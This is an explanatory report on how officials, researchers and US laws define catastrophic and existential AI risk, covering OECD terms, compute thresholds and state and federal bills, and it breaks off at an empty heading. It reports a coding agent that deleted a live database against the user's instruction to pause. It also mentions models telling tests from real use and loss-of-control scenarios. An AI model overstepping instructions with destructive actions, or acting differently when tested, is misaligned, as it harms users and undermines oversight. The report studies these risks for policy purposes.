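# Defining catastrophic AI risk for national security

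## What do hazard, incident, risk and catastrophe mean?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that the development, use or failure of artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a very large loss of life or wealth. Legislators, security officials, AI companies and researchers all use the phrase, but they differ on how large the loss must be. The threshold ranges from about fifty casualties in some documents to the death of a tenth of humanity in others. Ordinary AI harms such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy fall below this range because, although they hurt individuals or groups, no single case amounts to a catastrophe. Existential risk, the chance of human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation, lies above it.

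The terms hazard, incident, risk and catastrophe come from older fields, such as product safety, aviation and disaster relief, which gave them slightly different meanings. One of the main attempts to define them for AI comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, its experts deliberated for more than 18 months to give regulators in different countries common points of reference. *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, by OECD staff Perset and Aranda (2024), sets out the results.

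### One attack, from hazard to catastrophe

Suppose twelve hospitals share one system for patient records. The server that handles staff logins has an unrepaired flaw. A criminal group has access to an AI model that can find such flaws and write code to exploit them, but no one has attacked anything yet.

A safety engineer would already call both the flaw and the model's skill at exploiting it hazards. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard quoted in the OECD's *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (2023), defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". The OECD defines an "AI hazard" as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to an AI incident. The engineer's hazard is a thing or property that can remain unchanged for years, while the OECD's is mainly something that happens,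 which engineers call a "hazardous event". The two senses overlap, because "circumstance" can include standing conditions, and Perset and Aranda add that parts of a system's design, training and operating context can be hazards too. Still, the unrepaired server with no AI involved would be a hazard to the engineer but not an AI hazard to the OECD.

One night the group uses the model to attack the network. The model finds the flaw and produces working code, but a technician spots odd traffic and disconnects the server minutes before the code runs. The OECD's experts at first put near misses like this in a separate category between hazard and incident, then merged them into hazards because they saw no objective way to decide how close an event must come to causing harm. Since patients could plausibly have died, this one counts as a "serious AI hazard". Researchers at Georgetown University's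 Center for Security and Emerging Technology rank near-deaths alongside deaths in their own severity scale, so a failed attack can receive the same grade as a successful one.

A month later the group gets through. One hospital loses its appointment system for two days and staff go back to paper. Now there is an AI incident, which requires actual harm. Perset and Aranda list four kinds, any of which is enough:

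- harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The definition covers harm that an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly", so the criminals' part in the attack does not exclude the case.

Then an ambulance has to make a longer trip to a hospital with working computers, and the patient dies. A single death is enough to make an AI incident "serious", so the threshold for "serious" is far below "catastrophic". A "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure would also qualify, but that test fits ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) poorly, because a hospital that restores its records after three weeks has suffered a serious disruption but hardly an irreversible one.

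Suppose instead that all twelve hospitals are out of service for a month and neighbouring regions cannot absorb the patients. The OECD would call this an AI disaster, which it defines as a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. Perset and Aranda adapted the wording from the United Nations' disaster office and the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and whether an incident qualifies depends on the community affected. Sixty deaths might overwhelm a small island but barely strain a capital city's services.

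Finally, the same code spreads through hospitals in several countries and thousands of people die. Most people would call that a catastrophe, but the highest level on the OECD's scale is "disaster". "Catastrophe" appears only in a table of possible severity labels, without a definition. According to the OECD's stocktaking, severity terms without numbers risk being vague, but any number is somewhat arbitrary, and a dollar threshold means different things in different countries. That is a fair reason to avoid numbers, but American legislators wrote them into their statutes anyway.

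### Risk as probability and severity

Risk differs from the other terms because it can be a quantity. It combines the probability of a harm with its severity, most simply by multiplying the two. The figures below are invented.

| Event | Chance in a year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital loses its records for a day | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| All twelve hospitals fail for a month | 0.1% | 500 | 0.5 |
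| The same regional failure, once attackers have a capable AI model | 0.6% | 500 | 3.0 |

The regional failure in the middle row is 300 times less likely than the local one, yet it is the larger risk. Analysts in national security usually break the calculation down further. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing for policymakers, describes risk as a function of threat (who acts and why), vulnerability (where systems can fail) and consequence (what follows). The probability in the middle row could combine a 10% chance that a group attempts an attack with a 1% chance that the attempt succeeds. AI tools can reduce the time, cost and expertise that an attack requires. If they raise the chance of an attempt to 30% and the chance of success to 2%, the risk grows sixfold, even though each successful attack does no more damage than before.

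These calculations depend on accurate estimates, and rare events have no long record on which to base them. If the original chance of success were 0.1% instead of 1%, the regional failure would drop to 0.05 expected deaths a year, well below the local outage, so a tenfold error in one guess is enough to reverse the ranking.

Multiplying probability by severity also gives 500 deaths in one month the same weight as 500 single deaths spread over centuries. Few governments would accept that, since a health service can cope with the scattered deaths. Definitions of catastrophe avoid this problem by using severity alone. A catastrophe is then an outcome that is severe enough, and catastrophic risk is the chance of such an outcome.

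### Where large-scale harm comes from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), a scientific survey by more than 100 experts, sorts the dangers of general-purpose AI by source: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Any of the three could harm the hospitals.

The criminal attack is malicious use, or misuse, and so is help with a biological or chemical weapon. Evidence for cyber misuse is fairly strong. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

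A malfunction can cause harm that nobody intended. The hospitals might use an AI agent to test their defences, and the agent might exceed its instructions and wipe the records. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Beijing-based international organisation, describes a similar incident on a small scale. In July 2025, an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes. The extreme case is loss of control, a term Bengio and colleagues use for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence up to December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as autonomous operation.

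Systemic risks arise from widespread use of AI, even when no single model is at fault. Bengio and colleagues discuss lost jobs and weakened human judgement as examples. Harm could come more suddenly in financial markets. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, found in 2025 that a few suppliers provide the specialised chips, cloud services and pretrained models behind generative AI, so one disruption could hit many institutions at once. Twelve hospitals that all use one supplier's model to sort emergency patients would be exposed in the same way. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

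Ordinary AI harms come from these same sources. Using a cloned voice to trick a pensioner out of her savings is misuse, as the hospital attack is, but the two differ in how much harm they do at once. Ordinary harms are also far easier to count. The OECD runs a monitor that collects incidents and hazards from the news, and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups them into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, privacy and health. The World Internet Conference counted about 2,700 records in the monitor for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025 and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026.

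Those totals need careful interpretation because they depend on news coverage and how it is classified. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models sort news events into incidents, hazards and irrelevant items, and that an event can change from incident to hazard if most of the articles about it indicate a hazard. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation on the monitor, adds that incidents have held steady as a share of all AI-related news events, so part of the rise may reflect the growing volume of AI news. Even a real surge in voice fraud would be of little help in estimating the probability of a regional hospital failure.

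### Frontier models and the counting of operations

Laws on catastrophic AI risk mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Bengio and colleagues describe frontier AI as "particularly capable" general-purpose AI. That description is adequate for a survey, but a statute needs a more precise one so that developers can tell whether the law applies to their models. Legislators therefore chose a measure that can be counted, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while a model learns from its data.

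Engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb, about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

That falls just short of 10²⁶, the line in several American laws, and well above the 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act.

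The case for compute as a proxy rests on scaling laws, the finding that model performance has tended to improve in a regular way as developers add parameters, data and computation. Compute also has practical advantages over testing for danger directly. Developers must budget for it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high compute threshold exempts universities and small firms.

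The link between training compute and capability has weakened, however. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from refinement after the initial training and from extra computation while the model is answering, rather than from size alone. A training compute threshold doesn't count that extra computation. Developers can also train a small "student" model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation, and the small model might be enough for the hospital attackers.

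The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by its capabilities, with no fixed threshold for parameters or compute. This definition requires measuring those capabilities, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could leave dangerous abilities undetected. Compute is a poor measure of danger, but it still seems a reasonable way to decide which developers must check for it.

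### What policymakers use a definition for

The compute threshold is one way to decide which people and systems a rule covers. In the hospital case, it would bind the developer of the attackers' model if that model were large enough, but not the attackers or the hospital that left its server unrepaired.

Definitions also determine what people must report, so small changes in wording affect which reports are made. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that incident reports help developers prevent repeats, reveal new risks and let insurers estimate losses. An early draft of the EU's AI Act defined "serious incident" to include events that "might have led" to death or serious damage. The text that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024 covers only events that lead to harm, so it excludes near misses such as the technician's catch.

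*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 items for a standard report, seven of them mandatory. The mandatory items include severity, on a scale from hazard to disaster, but not the number of deaths, which is optional. An authority could therefore receive a report marked "disaster" and be unable to tell whether the event had passed a threshold of fifty casualties.

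The remaining use is setting priorities. The World Internet Conference ranks situations by urgency and potential consequences. Frequent, fast-spreading but local harms call for rapid response, and slow, widespread ones call for long-term monitoring. When a danger is both urgent and hard to reverse, the priority is testing before deployment, with a way to shut the system down. Everything else goes to routine management. The Conference sets no numerical thresholds for either scale and expects situations to move between categories as capabilities spread. For example, ransomware at one hospital calls for rapid response, while a tool that lets one group attack every hospital in a region calls for testing before release.

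## Where does a catastrophic risk end and an existential one begin?

Anyone who ranks AI dangers by their consequences has to decide where a catastrophe begins and where it becomes existential. Some authors ask whether governments can cope with the event, while others count the people it kills or harms. More recently, authors have looked at how the harm arises, or compared the outcome with what would have happened without the AI system. These approaches often give different answers for the same event.

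### A ladder based on government response

*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), which Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the case for defining catastrophe by response. They complained that people used "catastrophic risks" and "existential risks" inconsistently, sometimes as synonyms, and they thought the confusion did harm. Public debate had split between worries about bias and discrimination and a quarrel over human extinction. Dangers such as AI-assisted biological attacks, financial meltdowns and unintended nuclear exchanges were overlooked, although security agencies already work on closely related threats.

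US officials also use "existential risk" loosely outside AI. RAND (2024), which assessed global catastrophes for the US Department of Homeland Security, notes that Lloyd Austin called climate change an existential risk when he was Secretary of Defense. In 2021 the National Intelligence Council described existential risks as threats that could "damage life on a global scale", a much lower bar than extinction.

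Drexel and Withers propose a scale with four levels. An emergency calls for local crisis management, and a disaster calls for a regional response. A catastrophe requires the highest levels of state response, is "initially unmanageable or mismanaged", and causes large-scale losses of life or economic vitality. An existential event threatens to overwhelm every state's ability to respond, and ends in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. On this scale, an attack that destroys one hospital's records is an emergency, and an attack that disables every hospital in a region is a disaster. If an attack shut hospitals across the country and the national government could not restore care for weeks, that would be a catastrophe.

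Drexel and Withers want security officials to concentrate on catastrophes because the capabilities that could cause one are closer to development than those that could cause extinction. CNAS (2024) also called catastrophic risks "more likely" than existential ones when it announced the report. That claim is substantive only because the ladder treats the two as separate levels. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, which makes catastrophic risk at least as likely by definition.

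Predicting the likeliest AI catastrophes seemed too hard to Drexel and Withers, since so much depends on where people install the technology. They describe four "dimensions" of AI safety that shape such events:

- new capabilities, including latent ones that a model has but nobody has yet discovered
- technical failures, such as specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of its objective and defeats the purpose
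- integration into complex systems, where operators may trust a machine too much or lose the skill to take over when it fails
- the conditions of development, such as commercial and geopolitical competition, weak safety cultures and underinvestment in safety research

They expect the worst outcomes when model errors, overreliance on AI and rushed deployment combine. For example, a model that sorts emergency patients might misread an unusual infection, and nurses who have stopped checking its decisions would miss the error. If a vendor in a hurry had already installed the model in every hospital, the same error could happen in all of them.

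The report first recommended that companies, officials and journalists clearly separate the two terms. Drexel and Withers also wanted federal departments to study the use of AI in areas such as biosecurity, finance and nuclear command, building on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. They asked policymakers to support better testing of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. Their remaining proposals were to prepare for AI catastrophes abroad that might reach the United States, and to agree on measures with allies, such as extending existing norms on autonomous weapons. Throughout, they warned against fixating on worst cases at the expense of a technology they consider strategically indispensable.

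Concern about AI catastrophes abroad focuses largely on China, where Drexel and Withers see an "outsized likelihood" of them originating. They point to the Communist Party's push to accelerate AI, its record of mismanaging crises and its censorship of information about accidents. They add that countries that see themselves as slightly behind in a technology race have tended to take the greatest risks. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Hannah Kelley, who wrote an article on the subject with Drexel, cites survey evidence that about four in five Chinese people are more optimistic than worried about AI, compared with about 35% of Americans. She concedes that optimism alone does not make a country more dangerous, and puts more weight on a loose safety culture and a habit of forgetting disasters.

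Censorship is the strongest of these reasons, since engineers cannot learn from failures that nobody is allowed to report. But the argument is mostly about the conditions under which AI is developed. New capabilities are another of the report's dimensions, and American companies led in those, which would make the United States a likely place for the first dangerous models to appear. The definition also biases the result, because if mismanagement can turn a disaster into a catastrophe, a government that manages badly will have more catastrophes even when its AI systems fail no more often than others.

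### The ladder and American emergency law

American law has graded terms of its own. The nearest equivalents are as follows.

| Level in *Catalyzing Crisis* | Nearest term in US law | What the legal term requires |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | The President decides that state and local efforts need federal help |
| Disaster | Major disaster | A natural catastrophe, or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause, severe enough to warrant federal disaster aid |
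| Catastrophe | Catastrophic incident | Extraordinary casualties or damage, mass evacuations, or severe disruption in an area |
| Existential event | Existential risk | The potential for human extinction |

"Emergency" and "major disaster" come from the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-relief law, which is part of *Title 42* of the U.S. Code. They match the ladder less well than their names suggest. A legal emergency assumes that states need federal help, while Drexel and Withers's emergency needs only a local response. The legal term also covers efforts to "lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe", so the President can declare an emergency because of a catastrophe that has not happened yet. According to *Stafford Act*, a training page from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the President may declare some emergencies alone, but a major disaster needs a request from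 a governor or tribal chief executive who certifies that state or tribal and local governments are overwhelmed.

The definition of a major disaster seems to exclude some harms that AI could cause. Until 1988 its list of causes ended with "or other catastrophe", which could have covered almost anything. Congress then limited it to natural catastrophes, plus fires, floods and explosions from any cause. A cyberattack that stopped hospitals for a month without causing a fire, flood or explosion would not seem to qualify, however many people died, though the President could still declare an emergency.

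The same attack easily qualifies as a "catastrophic incident." Congress added this term to the U.S. Code after Hurricane Katrina and used it again in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now in *Title 6*. The term covers man-made disasters and includes disruption to the economy, national morale or government functions. The definition sets no numerical threshold and doesn't specify who declares such an incident. Under it, a catastrophic incident "may" rapidly exceed the resources of state and local governments, so the central test in Drexel and Withers's ladder is optional in the statute.

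### The same event in two countries

A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center also defines catastrophe by capacity, as a crisis in which the resources and structures meant to respond are overwhelmed and break down. One objection, which also applies to the OECD's "disaster", is that the same event can qualify in one country and not in another. Suppose the same attackers use the same code to close 40 hospitals in each of two countries, one with 60 hospitals and the other with 6,000. The first loses two-thirds of its hospitals and the second less than 1%.

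This is not a problem for a national planner. The health minister of the smaller country does face a catastrophe, and a definition that denied it would be useless to her. But the definition is harder for others to apply. A developer deciding whether to release a model cannot know which country's hospitals an attacker will choose, and so cannot tell whether the harm would count as catastrophic. If the two countries agreed to notify each other of catastrophes, only the smaller one would have to report an event of this size.

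Capacity also changes over time. Congress and the Trump administration are both considering reforms to FEMA, and the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding State Capacity for Emergency Management* (2026) finds that their differing proposals share the theme that states may need to play a larger role. Local and state responders now go first, and the federal government steps in when an incident exceeds their capacity, according to the Congressional Research Service. If federal help shrank and states did not make up the difference, the same attack that would be a disaster today could be a catastrophe two years from now.

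The top of the ladder avoids this problem because it refers to all states at once. However, it combines two tests, whether an event overwhelms every state and whether it is irreversible, and the ladder has no clear place for an event that meets only one. A pandemic could overwhelm every government for two years and then end, leaving survivors who rebuild. A permanent world dictatorship would be irreversible but might not overwhelm any state's emergency services.

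### What later events have overtaken

In June 2024 Drexel and Withers judged that existing AI systems did not yet significantly alter catastrophic risks in any single domain, at least not in obvious ways. That no longer holds in cybersecurity, because AI agents now find most of the vulnerabilities in competitions on real software. By November 2025 CNAS (2025) was itself describing "real and rapid progress" in capabilities relevant to national security. In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists wrote that increasingly capable systems worsen existing risks, including large-scale cyber operations, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and escalation between armed forces.

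The change is less clear for biological weapons. As of September 2025, Chin knew of no credible claims that AI models were suggesting previously unknown routes to such weapons, though help with known routes could be dangerous enough.

Drexel and Withers were also reassured that the use of AI in high-risk domains was still "nascent", which left time to guide it. The situation is now less reassuring in military affairs, where the Federation of American Scientists describes armed forces deploying a wide variety of AI tools both to support and to fight wars. One recommendation no longer has a legal basis, because President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025.

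### Counting the dead

A fixed threshold doesn't depend on national capacity. In their book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković offered rough bounds for a global catastrophe. An event that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion would be too small. One that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would count, even if part of the world escaped. They deliberately left the range in between vague. Some American documents on AI use a threshold of fifty casualties, 200 times lower than the 10,000 deaths Bostrom and Ćirković considered too few, although those documents don't claim to describe global events.

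In the 2022 Act, Congress defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale" (*Title 6* of the U.S. Code). It set no numerical threshold. The Act's examples include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and emerging technologies, and AI falls under the last of these. Its definition of a catastrophic incident refers to effects "in an area", so the same statute uses "catastrophic" for both a flooded city and a setback to human civilization.

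The highest threshold in common use is a tenth of humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, calls risks catastrophic when they affect about 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, across a wide area. Some forecasting studies use the same fraction but count deaths. The influenza pandemic of 1918, one of the chapter's historical examples, killed 50 to 100 million people, roughly 3 to 6% of humanity at the time. That death toll is below the 10% threshold, but the pandemic passes it if "affected" includes everyone who fell ill.

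The AI examples also fit poorly with the threshold of 10% of humanity. One is a cyberattack that cripples a single nation's financial system, but only India and China each have that many people. The threshold is too high for almost any national security purpose, since most countries could lose their entire population without reaching it.

### Where recovery becomes impossible

Many academic authors distinguish existential risk from catastrophic risk by whether humanity can recover. RAND traces much of this work to a paper in which Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect them). The thinning of the ozone layer was global but endurable, while a genocide is terminal for its victims but limited to one people. An existential risk is both global and terminal. It would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically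 curtail its potential.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord follows Bostrom and counts some outcomes with survivors as existential, such as a world locked under a totalitarian regime. The 2022 Act counts only extinction. RAND considers the definition used by the United Nations' disaster office closer to Bostrom's, because it also includes the irreversible end of human development. Three hypothetical events show how much the definitions differ.

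| Event | CNAS | The 2022 Act | Grey and Segerie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month-long blackout kills 3,000 people in a small country | Catastrophe for that country | Too small for a global catastrophe | Local harm |
| A pandemic kills half of humanity and the survivors rebuild | No clear place: every state fails, but the loss is reversible | Global catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| A permanent world dictatorship takes power with few deaths | No clear place: irreversible, but civilisation has not collapsed | Not existential, perhaps a global catastrophe | Existential catastrophe |

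Irreversibility is hard to use as a test because nobody can observe it while an event is under way. RAND makes this point about civilisation collapse, by which it means a fairly rapid breakdown of social and political order, usually with mass death and disintegrating governments. The survivors might recover, or they might die out later because they could no longer deflect an asteroid or because the collapse left them with pathogens and nuclear materials. Whether the original event was catastrophic or existential would depend on what happened long afterwards. The threshold for extinction is also disputed, as some researchers set it at a population below 5,000 instead of at zero.

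*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grades loss of control on a scale of severity and persistence (how difficult the harm is to interrupt) rather than treating it as a yes-or-no question. Officials can at least try to estimate persistence during a crisis, for example by asking whether they can still shut down the data centres a system runs on.

### Describing how the harm arises

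Chin starts from a conventional definition of catastrophic risk: widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. The new element is a profile of each risk along seven dimensions:

- intent: whether someone causes the harm deliberately
- competency: whether the system succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful
- entity: whether a human, an AI system or a combination is the source
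- polarity: whether one agent causes the harm or several do by interacting
- linearity: whether the harm follows a direct chain or arises from feedback and cascades
- reach: whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over to others
- order: whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one, as when mass unemployment leads to political breakdown

Chin's profile for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons is intentional, competent, human, single-agent, linear, internalised and first-order. The pathway is also direct, running from a model with the relevant capabilities (the hazard) to the release of a harmful agent (the event) to mass injury and death (the consequence). The entries point to countermeasures, namely checks on customers for intentional misuse and capability tests for a competent system. The entry for reach is hard to accept, because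 Chin uses "internalised" for harms that mostly stay with those directly involved in the activity, and the victims of an engineered virus would be almost entirely bystanders.

None of the seven dimensions measures the size of a risk. The cloned-voice fraud against a pensioner has nearly the same profile as the biological weapon, because both are deliberate, competent and direct. Drexel and Withers's four dimensions don't measure size either. Both schemes help officials decide what to do about a risk once they know it is large enough to matter.

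### A mathematical reference point

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures the size of a catastrophe without choosing a number of deaths. It concerns misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals that differ from what their designers wanted. Theorists usually compare such a system's performance with the best possible result, but this makes it hard to tell a disappointing outcome from a disastrous one. The worst possible result is also a poor benchmark, because only a malicious machine would aim for it. Loggers who cut down a rainforest, for example, harm its animals as a by-product, but the animals would fare worse if the loggers set out to torture them.

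Marklund and colleagues replace these with two other reference values. Both are expected returns, where a return is the sum of the rewards the designer would assign to each successive state of the world, with later rewards counting for less. The baseline value, V∅, is the expected return if nobody deploys the AI system. Anything below it is harmful, though the harm may be no worse than a broken vase. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is the expected return of a course of events unrelated to what the designer wants. Formally, those events follow the probability distribution with the shortest computer program, independently of the designer's preferences. The system's performance V is then η-catastrophic (η, or eta, is a number from 0 to 1) if

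V ≤ V∅ − η(V∅ − V⊥)

A performance that is 0.5-catastrophic has lost at least half of the distance between the baseline and orthogonal values.

The simplest example in the paper is a 48-by-48 grid with edges that wrap around. One square is the best place to be and another is the worst, and each is equally likely to be on any square. Reward is high near the best square and negative near the worst. A path chosen without regard to their locations gains as much as it loses on average, so the orthogonal value is 0. The baseline value is higher, at 7.8, because past human effort has already brought the starting point near the best square, which is worth about 4.1, and continued human effort would bring it closer, which adds about 3.7.

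A system that scored 8 would do some good, even if a better one were possible. A system that scored 7 would do harm, but would destroy only about a tenth of the value of everything people had done and were going to do. At 3.9 half of that value would be gone, and at 0 all of it would be.

Marklund and colleagues admit that a low score on a grid is not obviously a catastrophe, so they turn to the computer game Minecraft, in which players build cities out of blocks. After a player has spent a long time building, a world unrelated to that player's wishes might be a random jumble of blocks or only air. Both are very easy to describe. By the paper's count, the essential part of a program for the random jumble takes 12 symbols. A program for a city with fine buildings and parks would take many more, so no program that short should produce one. A program that short also shouldn't produce the player's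 worst nightmare, which in the paper's example is a city of giant spiders. The orthogonal value thus represents the loss of what people have built, without any malice. The argument is informal, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that someone could contrive a programming language in which it fails.

This captures the common intuition that a catastrophe undoes what people have achieved. But it does not set a threshold for catastrophe, because the user still has to choose η, and choosing 0.1 or 0.5 is as much a judgement as choosing fifty deaths or ten million.

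The definition also uses averages, which can hide the cases that worry security planners. Suppose a system has a 99% chance of scoring 8 on the grid and a 1% chance of scoring 0. Its expected score is 7.92, which is above the baseline, so the definition does not even class the system as harmful.

The definition excludes misuse because it measures outcomes by the designer's preferences. If a terrorist builds a system to spread a disease and it succeeds, the system has performed well by that standard. The definition also leaves the line between catastrophic and existential harm blurred. With the discounting in the grid example, the first 20 steps carry about 88% of the total weight, so losing everything permanently counts as only slightly worse than losing it for 20 steps. Weaker discounting would make permanence matter more.

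### Small harms that add up

A severity scale classifies events one at a time. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that an existential catastrophe might not be a single event. Kasirzadeh calls familiar scenarios, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, "decisive". In the "accumulative" alternative, many smaller AI-related harms interact over years. Manipulation, security weaknesses and the erosion of economic and political institutions make a society less resilient, until a shock it would once have survived causes irreversible collapse. Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND has similarly compared AI to climate change, as a possible "slow-moving catastrophe" that diminishes institutions and human agency.

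Suppose, for example, that a country begins with 100 units of capacity to respond to crises. Every year AI-related fraud, outages and disinformation use up 10 units, and the country rebuilds 4. After ten years it has 40 units left, so it can no longer contain a hospital attack that takes 50 units, which it could have managed at the start. Each of the yearly harms might have been too small to meet any severity threshold.

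A definition based on the size of a single event misses this process until the end. Drexel and Withers's ladder handles it better, because smaller events count as catastrophes when the capacity to cope is lower. They also note that AI can erode a state's ability to cope by degrading public information. But the ladder would classify only the final attack, not the ten years before it. Marklund and colleagues' definition follows a whole course of events, so gradual losses count, but it applies to one system at a time. The damage in Kasirzadeh's scenario could come from thousands of systems, each only slightly below its baseline.

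If the argument is accepted too readily, any fraud or outage could be seen as contributing to the end of civilisation, and the word "existential" would no longer help anyone set priorities. Whether repeated harms become existential depends mainly on how fast a society recovers between them. If the country in the example rebuilt 10 units a year instead of 4, its capacity would never decline and the yearly harms would remain ordinary ones. Counting incidents is not enough to tell the two cases apart, because a count doesn't measure how long hospitals, banks and public trust take to recover.

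## How do American laws and bills define catastrophic risk?

Three American states have passed laws on catastrophic AI risk, and all three now use about the same severity threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The main federal bill uses these numbers too. The definitions also include other conditions, so an event can kill hundreds of people and still not qualify as catastrophic.

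### From "critical harm" to fifty people

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, used the term "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties", and it included other grave harms "of comparable severity". These vague phrases would have helped determine which models developers could release, because the bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

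Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued mainly that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. He then assembled a group of academics and industry experts. According to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the group endorsed a "trust but verify" approach.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not forbid them to release dangerous models. It replaced the term "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", dropped the open-ended category and doubled the damage threshold to $1 billion. Early drafts set the casualty threshold at 100 people, but legislators lowered it to 50 deaths or serious injuries before Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

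New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered "critical harm" to 100 or more people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators had agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which made Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. The version that the state Senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word.

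The federal version began as a 269-page discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who later split it into separate bills. LawAI, a legal think tank, reports that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, persuaded Trahan to support the draft. The bill on catastrophic risk is H.R. 9925, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the two sponsors introduced on 23 July.

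Anthropic has also written a bill and confirmed in October 2026 that it was circulating a draft among lawmakers, as AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports. The draft would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of harm above the same two thresholds.

| Measure | Severity threshold | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | "Mass casualties" or $500 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
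| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 people or $1 billion | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | First 100 people or $1 billion, then close to California's | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | As in SB 53 | Signed; safety plans and audits start in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | As in SB 53 | In House committees |
| Anthropic's draft (federal) | As in SB 53, but the risk must be imminent | Circulating among lawmakers |
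| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (federal) | None | Introduced in September 2025, not passed |

Federal bills that have not passed will lapse when a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

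Trahan has outlined a revised FRONTIER Act, but according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), she had not released the text by late November. The Senate has a rival draft from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. Gold's sources for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) considered it the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027.

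### The definition, clause by clause

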